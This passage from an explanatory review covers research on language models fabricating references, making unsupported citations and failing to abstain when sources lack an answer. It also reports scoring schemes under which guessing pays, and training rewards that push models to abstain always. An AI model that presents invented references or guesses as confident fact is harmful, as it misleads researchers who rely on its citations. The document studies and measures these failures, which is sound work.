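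The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. An entry has about eight applicable fields, so even a modest error rate per field leaves many entries with a mistake. Most errors were omissions, and only 1.8% of fields were fabricated. The models got 92.7% of fields right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though they nearly always searched. In the main scores, the author field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched. Requiring every surname to match reduced author accuracy from about 91% to 80%.

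The researchers' remedy is a small program called clibib. Given a DOI or another identifier, it retrieves the record through software from the reference manager Zotero, without a language model rewriting anything. In one test, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched and wrote. This raised their accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but it also made 4.8% of the previously correct fields wrong. In a second test, all three models finished their entries first, clibib fetched the records separately, and the models then corrected their entries against those records. Accuracy rose to 91.5%, the share of completely correct entries rose to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the previously correct fields became wrong.

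Separating the search from the correction probably helps, because the model then only has to compare two entries. But the test favours the two-stage version, which looked up each paper with the address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, whereas the models in the first version had to find the address themselves. The researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so the corrected entries and the key can contain the same errors. A user who starts from a wrong DOI should expect less improvement.

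The remedy works best on entries with one or two wrong fields, 58% of which it fully repaired. It fully repaired only two of the 14 entries in which the model had described a different paper, and it can't create a record for a work that doesn't exist.

### Shortcuts that need no database

A real paper has a fixed title that several models may reproduce, while invented titles can vary from one answer to the next. Naser used this difference to filter references without looking them up. Of the titles that only one of his ten models cited, 16.5% matched a real record, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Repeating a prompt works similarly. When one model received the same prompt three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared only once were confirmed, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

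Both filters favour highly cited papers. The confirmed references had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, whereas a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations, according to Naser. A specialist article such as Brandt's study of bumblebees and motorway noise might appear in only one answer, and the filter would discard it. Discarding real papers could lead to invented gaps, because existing research would appear to be missing.

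Agreement is also weaker evidence if the models resemble each other. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Related models may produce the same invented reference, and a single model may produce the same one repeatedly. Invented references can also spread. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) notes that *GhostCite* traced one fabricated citation to 16 separate papers. In their database check, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fake cited by enough papers could pass.

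Naser also trained a classifier using only the text of the references. False references tended to have fewer authors and rarely included "et al." (5%, compared with 22% of confirmed ones). Given one false and one confirmed reference, the classifier ranked the false one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. For references from models left out of its training data, the average was 83.4%, and for Kimi K2.5 the figure was only 67.2%.

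The labels are also a weakness, because many of the references that Naser labelled hallucinated were real works that matched their records imperfectly. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise careless references. It could help decide which references to look up first, but it could easily flag a genuine paper by a single author. Probes inside a model also avoid the need for a database, but they require access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

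### Does the cited work support the claim?

A reference can pass all these checks and still be an unsupported citation. Only three of the seven verification tools that *sciwrite-lint* compares test for unsupported citations. To do so, a tool has to find each claim in the manuscript, link it to the right reference, obtain the cited work, select the relevant passages and decide whether they support the claim.

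*RefVerifier* (2026) measured several of these steps on eight real manuscripts with 153 hand-checked pairs of claims and references. The tool found every claim and matched every citation marker to the right entry in the reference list. It assigned 86% of claims to the correct citation. Its final verdict, chosen from four options, was right 71% of the time. The tool took about 11 minutes to check a typical paper.

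Obtaining the text of a cited article can also introduce errors, especially if the article is behind a paywall. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) compares the claim with a passage and, where possible, the abstract. If the catalogues have no abstract, a language model searches the web for one. The model is instructed not to copy the citation's wording and present it as the abstract, because the tool could then compare the claim with a paraphrase of itself and mark it as supported.

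Liu and colleagues distinguish nine ways a citation can misrepresent its source. They gave eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the right passage for each citation, so that they tested only the final judgement of whether the citation was correct and, if not, what type of error it contained. Of the 1,453 examples, 504 were correct citations. The models had the most difficulty with errors that depend on meaning, such as over-generalisation or partial support. Extended reasoning improved their scores for naming the type of error by 13 points out of 100 on average, but improved their scores for deciding whether a citation was correct by only 1.4 points.

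People also disagree on this task. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators scored 0.63 on one part of the data and 0.76 on the other. Most of the citation errors in the data were deliberate distortions of correct citations, which may be easier to recognise than authors' accidental mistakes.

Two automatic judges can give quite different results for the same citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 to assess one set of citations in answers to biomedical questions. GLM-5.1 classified 15.9% of them as pointing to a real paper that did not support the claim, compared with 10.6% for Opus. Both models had only titles and abstracts, so they could not confirm details that appear only in the body of a paper.

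Unsupported citations are much more common than fabricated references, even in papers written without AI. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical studies that found quotation errors in 25.4% of citations, about half of them major. *sciwrite-lint* cites a later recalculation that put the total error rate at 14.5%. Because unsupported citations are more common, an imperfect checker is more useful for finding them than for finding fabricated references. If 14.5% of citations are wrong, a tool that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of sound citations will be right in about 40% of its flags. If the tool looked for fabricated references with the same accuracy, and they were as rare as in the Lancet audit, it would be right about once in 6,000 flags.

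## Do models notice when the papers do not contain the answer?

The tools described so far check an answer after a model has written it. It would be better if the model abstained when the papers contain no answer. In some tests recent models nearly always do, but in others they invent something almost half the time. How often they abstain depends a lot on why the answer is missing.

### Four ways for an answer to be missing

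Suppose the bumblebee student uploads the orchard study by Okafor and Lind and asks how windy it was during the experiment. The article doesn't report wind speed, so the model should tell her that.

She then asks a tool that searches her research group's folder of PDFs how much bee visits fell beside a motorway. Brandt measured this, but nobody in the group has saved Brandt's article. The tool should reply that the folder doesn't contain the answer, which is a much weaker claim than "nobody has measured this".

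Nobody can yet answer her question about whether colonies get used to the noise over a summer. To say so with any confidence, a model needs to know about far more than the papers in one folder.

Finally, she asks how many colonies Hartmann and Silva observed. The question assumes their paper exists, and a good answer would challenge that assumption instead of giving a number.

A model can easily confuse these cases, because each time it has a question and some text that doesn't answer it.

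### How researchers write questions without answers

In the early tests, the text was either too short to contain the answer or happened not to contain it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes how SQuAD 2.0 (2018) added unanswerable questions, designed to fool a model, to an existing set of questions about short passages. For QASPER (2021), people wrote questions about research papers after seeing only the title and abstract, and sometimes the full text did not contain an answer.

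Researchers can also delete information needed to reach the answer. *Load-Bearing Context* removed a single example from each of a set of language puzzles, so that every unsolvable puzzle could be compared with its solvable original. If a model treats the two versions differently, the deleted example must be the reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cut the background information from mathematics and science problems and left only the final question.

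Researchers make a question unanswerable from a collection by removing the documents that contain the answer or by asking about something more recent. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) took the second approach in *DeclineCraft*. They used a copy of a wiki about the video game Minecraft from 31 March 2025 and asked about features that the wiki documented only later. A model could still have learned these answers in training, so the researchers also measured how often models answered correctly without the wiki.

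Şenol and colleagues describe SelfAware, an earlier dataset of questions that nobody can answer because they are speculative, subjective or without scientific consensus. Somebody may answer one of these questions later, so the label "unanswerable" can go out of date. Questions about nonexistent things usually come from recombining parts of real names.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

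Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, into a test with more than 35,000 questions. It covers unknown answers, false premises, missing context, unclear requests, matters of opinion and facts that may have changed since a model's training. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained on the unanswerable questions. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was unanswerable. Another language model classified the responses, with 88% accuracy on those that people checked.

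No model did well on every dataset. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of "known unknowns" to almost zero on the medical dataset MediQ. Models generally did best on questions that have no known answer. That may not help the student much, because the wording of her question about colonies gives no sign that nobody has studied it. Model size made almost no difference, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

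Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found, surprisingly, that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where such models are supposed to excel. When one of them had more room to reason, its answers to solvable problems improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers. In a model whose training stages are public, abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages of post-training and fell in the last one, which used such rewards.

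In a newer study, Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of which can run with or without reasoning. Without access to the wiki, eight of the 13 acknowledged missing knowledge significantly less often when they reasoned, by 14 percentage points on average, and none did so more often. In place of "I don't know", the models mostly denied that the thing in the question existed rather than inventing an answer. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that this is not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, although it exists and provides 4.

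Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure, because the model could not know whether somebody had added the item since its training. When they counted denials as abstention, their results on reasoning changed. So the apparent harm from reasoning depends partly on whether an unjustified denial is better than a guess. In literature analysis it often isn't, because a model that correctly denies that the paper by Hartmann and Silva exists could say the same about a real paper published last month and lead the student to ignore it.

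Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date or size and how often it acknowledged missing knowledge.

### Passages that almost answer the question

When a model with search lacks the answer, it usually still has passages on the right subject. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passages don't have to be true, so one can judge whether they are sufficient without knowing the right answer.

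Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand. In 52 of them the passages were insufficient, and five models responded as follows.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

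The models, all from 2024, each abstained on at least half of the questions, but the worst still gave wrong answers to two in five of them. Each question accounts for about two percentage points in these results.

On larger and more ordinary sets of questions, models answered 35% to 62% correctly even when the passages were insufficient, because they remembered the answer, filled in a missing step or guessed correctly between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining automatically when the passages are insufficient. Answering anyway is riskier in a literature review, because a correct answer from memory can still come with an unsupported citation.

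Joren and colleagues think retrieval makes models too willing to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. But these figures seem to come from a dataset in which 77% of the passages contained enough information to answer the question, so most of the additional answers may have been justified.

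Thakur and colleagues looked separately at questions that neither the wiki nor the model's memory could answer. In 38 of 40 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two, supplying five retrieved passages made the model significantly more likely to acknowledge that it lacked the answer. For example, a passage that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor makes it fairly easy to notice that copper is missing.

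More searching then undid some of the improvement. When models could ask for up to two further rounds of retrieval, they acknowledged missing knowledge less often in 30 of the 40 configurations, and the average rate was only 46%. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the search query and reranking the results also reduced abstention in all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested this way, although reranking had improved the citations in OpenScholar. A plausible explanation is that more closely related passages make a subject look covered. If the same happens with research papers, deep research agents are especially at risk because they search repeatedly. However, a game wiki is very different from scientific literature, and nobody has shown this effect there.

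### Things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested how models respond to names that refer to nothing. They made the names by combining parts of real technical terms, as in "entermolecule chemistry", or parts of real event names, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept the 62,411 combinations that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some may still refer to real things, since a web search flagged 4.6% as real, but removing these did not change the findings.

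The wording of the question had a large effect. The table shows the share of invented technical terms for which each model supplied information instead of abstaining.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" | "Where was it discovered?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
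| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

The first question leaves open whether the term is real, and the others imply that it is. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newer models in the test, usually recognised that a term was invented when asked directly but explained its meaning in two cases out of five. GPT-OSS-20B invented less when it reasoned more, so the AbstentionBench result doesn't mean that more reasoning is always harmful.

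The student could sensibly ask the model whether the paper by Hartmann and Silva exists before asking what it found, but she would still need to look the paper up. In the *GhostCite* tests, chatbots did worse than chance at judging whether references were real.

A response that correctly declines to answer can still contain invented information. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found false or made-up information in 11 of them. When asked about a fictitious "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known accident, then described another invented accident in detail.

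All these models worked without a search engine. Jung and Gonen observed that the chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web first, and that this often helps them abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. They did not measure the effect. They also warn that a search for a rare term may return a few pages and the model may still invent an answer, that searches in languages other than English may miss things that do exist, and that hospitals or security agencies may not allow searches. A fabricated reference is harder to handle than a nonsense term, because a search for Hartmann and Silva would return plenty of real papers about noise and bees, and the model would have to notice that none of them is the one in the question.

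### Tests on collections of scientific papers

Few tests use a collection like the student's folder. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*, built one from 378 documents about silicon detectors, which record the paths of particles in physics experiments. They wrote 12 of the 60 queries in their main set so that no passage in the collection would support an answer. They told a language model to use only the retrieved passages and to return "ABSTAIN" if the evidence was insufficient. Using both keyword search and search by meaning, the system abstained on all 12.

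They also tried a wider form of retrieval that used a graph of related concepts to move from the first results to neighbouring ones. This was more likely to find plausible passages for the unsupported queries, which weakened the signal that the collection had no answer. For example, a passage about the timing of one detector is easy to mistake for evidence about a similar detector that received a different radiation dose.

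Twelve out of twelve sounds conclusive, but it is compatible with a fairly unreliable system. If a system abstains on a share r of all unsupported queries, and the queries are independent, its chance of abstaining on 12 in a row is

r¹²

A system that wrongly answers one unsupported query in ten (r = 0.9) would get a perfect score 28% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 12 extends down to about 74%. To exclude a true rate below 95% by the same standard, Gao and colleagues would have needed 72 queries without a mistake. They note that they didn't check every passage in the collection to confirm that the 12 queries were unsupported.

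In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) ran a larger and better controlled test. Their system, Munin, lets a research group search its own papers with a language model that runs on the group's computers. They asked it 50 biology questions, each of which depended on a single paper in the collection. Then they removed those papers and asked again. They disconnected the system from the internet both times so that it could not find the missing papers elsewhere.

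| Model inside Munin | Correct, paper present | Abstained, paper present | Correct, paper removed | Abstained, paper removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64% | 30% | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 | 54% | 42% | 4% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 34% | 4% | 80% |

The models answered 79 questions correctly between them when the papers were present. When Fischer and colleagues removed the papers, the models answered only four of those 79 incorrectly and abstained on most of the rest. But they also abstained on 30% to 42% of the questions when the right paper was available, so Munin notices missing answers partly because it tends to abstain in general.

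Models abstained much more often with a simpler system. Fischer and colleagues put five retrieved documents into the prompt and asked 199 questions whose source papers were all in the collection. Qwen3.6 abstained on 75% of them and Qwen3.8 on 50%. With the full version of Munin, which reads papers in several steps and can search the web, both models abstained on less than 8%. The models were right to notice that the five documents often did not contain the answer, even though the collection did. A refusal after one quick search is therefore poor evidence that a collection lacks the answer.

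Fischer and colleagues also asked Munin, this time with web search, about 100 nonexistent papers, 80 identified by an unregistered DOI and 20 by a title and a claim. The two Qwen models refused 98 and 100 of the requests. gpt-oss-20b refused at least 72, and most of its other attempts ended without an answer. These rates are far better than those in *PhantomBench*, presumably because Munin can look up an identifier. No model cited a paper from the collection in place of the nonexistent one, but this measure would miss an invented DOI that belonged to no paper in the collection.

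### Why a test also needs answerable questions

The system abstained on all 12 unsupported detector queries, but so would a program that replied "the papers don't say" to everything. Gao and colleagues also included 48 answerable queries, but they used them to test retrieval and did not score the written answers, so the result can't show whether the system recognizes missing answers or just abstains often. Counting how many refusals were justified doesn't solve the problem, because every refusal is justified when every question in a test is unanswerable.

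Şenol and colleagues, for example, score a model on the share of questions on which it abstains or hedges, and on the share on which it avoids an unqualified false answer. A model that always abstains gets a perfect 1 on both. Some of their 3,000 questions are about obscure facts and do have an answer, and answering one of these correctly without hedging lowers a model's first score. The researchers partly compensate with a third score, for how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers, and with a separate check that models can find information in a document that contains it.

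Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that rewarding a model for abstaining can produce one that never attempts an answer.

Some of the strongest models of late 2026 show a milder form of the problem. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about changes in land seen from satellites, included 12 questions without enough evidence to answer them, and each model attempted each one three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. Astra and Opus differed much more on recognition questions that did have answers. Astra abstained in 38.8% of those runs, usually without opening an image, compared with 4.2% for Opus. Astra declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Opus answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

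## How can a model be made to say that it does not know?

Developers compare models by their test scores, and most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Changing the scoring is therefore one way to make models abstain more often. Another is to add a step that decides whether an answer is reliable enough to show. Every method below also withholds some correct answers, so its value depends on how many errors it removes compared with how many correct answers it withholds.

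### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so on average guessing never scores worse than abstaining. The 2025 paper from OpenAI points out that this also applies to models with search, because guessing is still the best option when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing factual errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, but it answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% incorrectly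 and abstained on most questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors and telling the model the price. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 60% chance, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should abstain. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty for errors, as in ordinary grading.

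School examinations have long used penalties for wrong answers. Stating the penalty in the question is new, and it lets one model guess in some situations and abstain in others. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers counted, it abstained on 1.5% of questions and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini did under the same instruction.

However, a model can follow a threshold only if it can judge how likely it is to be right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show how much less a model would hallucinate if its developers had used such tests throughout training.

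### Answering only the safer questions

In selective prediction, a system attaches a confidence score to each answer and shows only the answers that reach a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions for which it shows an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold shows how risk changes as the system withholds more answers.

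Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores include 15 of the errors, withholding those 20 leaves 25 errors in 80 answers, an error rate of 31%. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the 20 answers include only about eight errors, and withholding them leaves the error rate at about 40%.

The probabilities a model assigns to its own answers can serve as confidence scores, but post-training can make them less reliable, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) instead calculated confidence from the evidence. They used two scientific datasets. SciFact contains claims paired with evidence sentences that may support them, refute them or do neither. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical abstracts, with the answers yes, no or maybe.

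Their system first has a language model break the claim into conditions, usually two to four, and mark the critical ones. "Traffic noise reduces bumblebee visits" might become three conditions: that a study observed bumblebees, that it exposed them to traffic noise, and that visits fell. A second, much smaller model then compares each condition with each evidence sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence supports or contradicts it. The system applies fixed thresholds to these probabilities to label each condition supported, contradicted or missing.

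For SciFact, the system judges a claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information". The rule for PubMedQA is looser, and the system answers yes if the evidence supports at least one condition and contradicts none.

For each critical condition, the system subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest support probability. The confidence score is the largest of these differences across all conditions, ignoring sign. One clear condition can therefore produce a high score even when evidence for another is missing. The score also can't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence, because the difference is close to zero in both cases.

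Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models. The table shows the error rates for three of them at different levels of coverage.

| Model | PubMedQA, all answered | 90% answered | 80% answered | SciFact, all answered | 90% answered | 80% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
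| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |

The researchers conclude that abstention reduces errors substantially and matters more than the choice of model. On SciFact, withholding a fifth of the answers lowered the error rate by about ten percentage points. On PubMedQA, however, all six models had a higher error rate when they answered 80% or 90% of the questions than when they answered all of them. The error rate averaged over all levels of abstention was lower than the rate with no abstention, so abstention helped only when the system refused many more questions.

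The SciFact results have another problem. When the researchers removed the comparison with the evidence, the system answered "not enough information" for every claim and scored 100%. It scored 0% when they forced it to give a definite verdict. These scores imply that "not enough information" was the correct label for every claim scored. The full system therefore gave a definite verdict on about 60% of claims that the evidence could not settle. The test can't show how often the system would refuse to judge a claim that does have good evidence.

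The similarity between models is also weak evidence that the choice of model matters little, because the same small model judged the evidence every time. The language models affected the result only through the conditions they wrote, which could lower accuracy. When the researchers left out the conditions for GPT-5.2 and checked each PubMedQA question as a whole, accuracy rose from 35% to 55%. They attribute the better results to greater caution, but accuracy rose even with every question answered, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

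The method takes fairly little compute. For three conditions and ten evidence sentences, it needs one call to a language model and 30 quick comparisons by the small model.

### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. OpenAI's paper describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

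Kalai and colleagues turned this into a simple check. A model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system shows the first; otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results on SimpleQA under ordinary prompts. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
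|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. It also reduced every model's accuracy, so developers who compete on accuracy have a reason not to use it. The check requires three calls to the model per question instead of one.

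With longer answers, the system has to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, handles this by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the bumblebee student asks a model five times what Okafor and Lind found. If all five answers mean that honeybee visits fell, H is 0. If three mean this and two mean that noise had no effect, H is 0.67. If no two answers agree, H is 1.61, the maximum for five answers. The system declines to answer when H is above a chosen value. This method requires the system to generate several answers per question and compare them to group those with the same meaning.

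### Errors that a model repeats every time

Both methods measure agreement, and a model can agree with itself and be wrong. If it gives the same false answer with probability q each time, the chance that n independent samples all contain that answer is

qⁿ

If each sample repeats the error with probability q = 0.5, five samples all repeat it only 3% of the time, so sampling nearly always reveals some disagreement. With q = 0.95, they all repeat it 77% of the time. If the model always gives the same false answer, q is 1 and the entropy is 0 regardless of the number of samples, which is the same score as for a fact the model always states correctly.

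Most of the errors that remained in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues were probably of this kind, although the model may also have mistaken some inconsistent pairs for consistent ones. A two-answer check can miss an error even when the model does not give the same wrong answer every time. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3, although there is only one. If a model always gives one of two wrong answers, two independent answers will match at least half the time.

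Models sometimes repeat mistakes from their training text. They can also repeat mistakes from retrieved papers, such as the articles that wrongly described the Spanish plume as moist air.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, distinguish random guesses from persistent errors by changing the wording of the prompt. They find that many hallucinations change with the wording, which suggests guessing. Rewording a question may therefore expose some errors that look stable under a single prompt. Persistent errors remain after rewording and can only be found by checking the answer against a source outside the model, such as the original paper.

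### Guarantees and what they assume

A developer who uses a confidence score still has to choose the threshold below which the model abstains. Conformal methods set this threshold using examples with known answers, called a calibration set, and come with a mathematical guarantee. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses a conformal method to decide when a model should abstain. The method kept the hallucination rate within the chosen limit on several sets of general questions. It abstained much less than methods based on the model's own probabilities on a dataset with long answers, and performed about the same on short trivia answers.

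Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, applied the idea to unsupported citations. They start with citations that people have labelled as unsupported. A small model, the verifier, gives each one a score for how well the passage seems to support the claim. The researchers sort the n scores from lowest to highest and choose a tolerance α, the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss. The threshold is the score in position

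k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, k is 90, so the system flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99 scores. A new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the old ones. It is flagged in 90 of these positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being caught.

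The guarantee holds for any verifier, even one that assigns scores at random, but with random scores the system would also flag about 90% of the genuine citations. A better verifier reduces these false alarms, which the guarantee does not limit. The guarantee is also an average over all errors, so the system could miss far more than 10% of a difficult type, such as over-generalisation.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new cases are alike enough that their order carries no information. Goo and colleagues found that the guarantee held on human-labelled data they had set aside. It extends to other material only if the unsupported citations there are no harder to recognise. Otherwise somebody has to label new examples and recalibrate, which is the method's main drawback.

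*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) shows that, without recalibration, the share of correct claims could fall below the guaranteed level when the calibration claims came from a different source than the test claims, especially if that level was high. A threshold set on well-known medical papers is therefore not guaranteed to work for claims about traffic noise and bees.

Retrieval can also fail before the calibrated step begins, as it would if a search missed Brandt's article. According to *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the guarantee depends on an assumption about the evidence, and such a failure invalidates that assumption.

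### Judging the evidence before answering

With one extra call, a system can ask a model whether the passages are sufficient before anyone answers, instead of measuring confidence in an answer. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) tested this judgement by GPT-4o on 11 sets of general questions, using the method of Joren and colleagues. Where reference answers were available, the study first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without the passages. The judgement's accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. The lowest figure includes MuSiQue-Full, in which about half the questions are unanswerable, so the judgement there was little better than chance.

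Jain and Garimella found that direct judgements work well when a particular fact is missing but poorly when the answer requires inference. Their alternative, identify-then-verify, has the model name the missing information first. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, describes what is missing five times because its answers often contradict each other. For example, given a passage about Metallica's earnings from a 2004 tour, the model found the answer in one attempt and called the passage insufficient in another.

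A program then selects the description closest in meaning to all the others. Finally, GPT-4o checks whether that information is really absent from the passages. If GPT-4o finds it, the system classifies the evidence as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

| Dataset | Direct judgement | Identify-then-verify | With strict verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% | – |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 72.1% | – |
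| CouldAsk, BBC news | 63.9% | 78.8% | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method did better on nine of the 11 datasets and much worse on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval. Its verifier accepted reasonable inferences, which count as mistakes on these two datasets. One question was who owns the railway lines in the Australian state of Victoria, and the passage listed only the companies that run trains on them. The verifier inferred that the operators were responsible for the lines and labeled the passage sufficient.

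When Jain and Garimella told the verifier to accept only explicit statements, the method beat the direct judgement on both datasets. But they used only the part of FaithEval in which the answer is always missing, so a stricter verifier was unlikely to do worse there. They don't report how strictness affects the other nine datasets, where it might cause needless refusals. For literature analysis, a strict setting still seems safer, because a lenient verifier could accept a study of honeybees as evidence about bumblebees.

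The final check corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the first stage. The whole method takes five calls to a small model and one to a large one, compared with a single call for the direct judgement.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can also train a model to abstain, so that it needs no extra step. The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that this creates the same incentive as the penalty described above, so the model's expected reward is highest when it answers only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

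It is difficult for a model to learn which questions it can answer. Suppose 20% of its answers are correct when training begins, and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.75. Always answering then earns 0.2 on average and always abstaining earns 0.75, so training may push the model to abstain every time before it learns which questions it can answer. This may be why the model trained by Arora and colleagues never attempted an answer. If abstaining earned only 0.1, always answering would earn more, and training could favour guessing instead. The reverse problem appeared in AbstentionBench, where abstention fell after a final training stage that rewarded correct answers.

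Training a model to say that it does not know adds no computation to later answers, but only someone who can retrain the model can use this method. It also fixes the model's level of caution, unless the developers vary how confident the training prompts require it to be before answering. A single level would not suit a student who wants bold suggestions for a reading list but cautious statements about evidence.

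### Does abstention make a tool useless?

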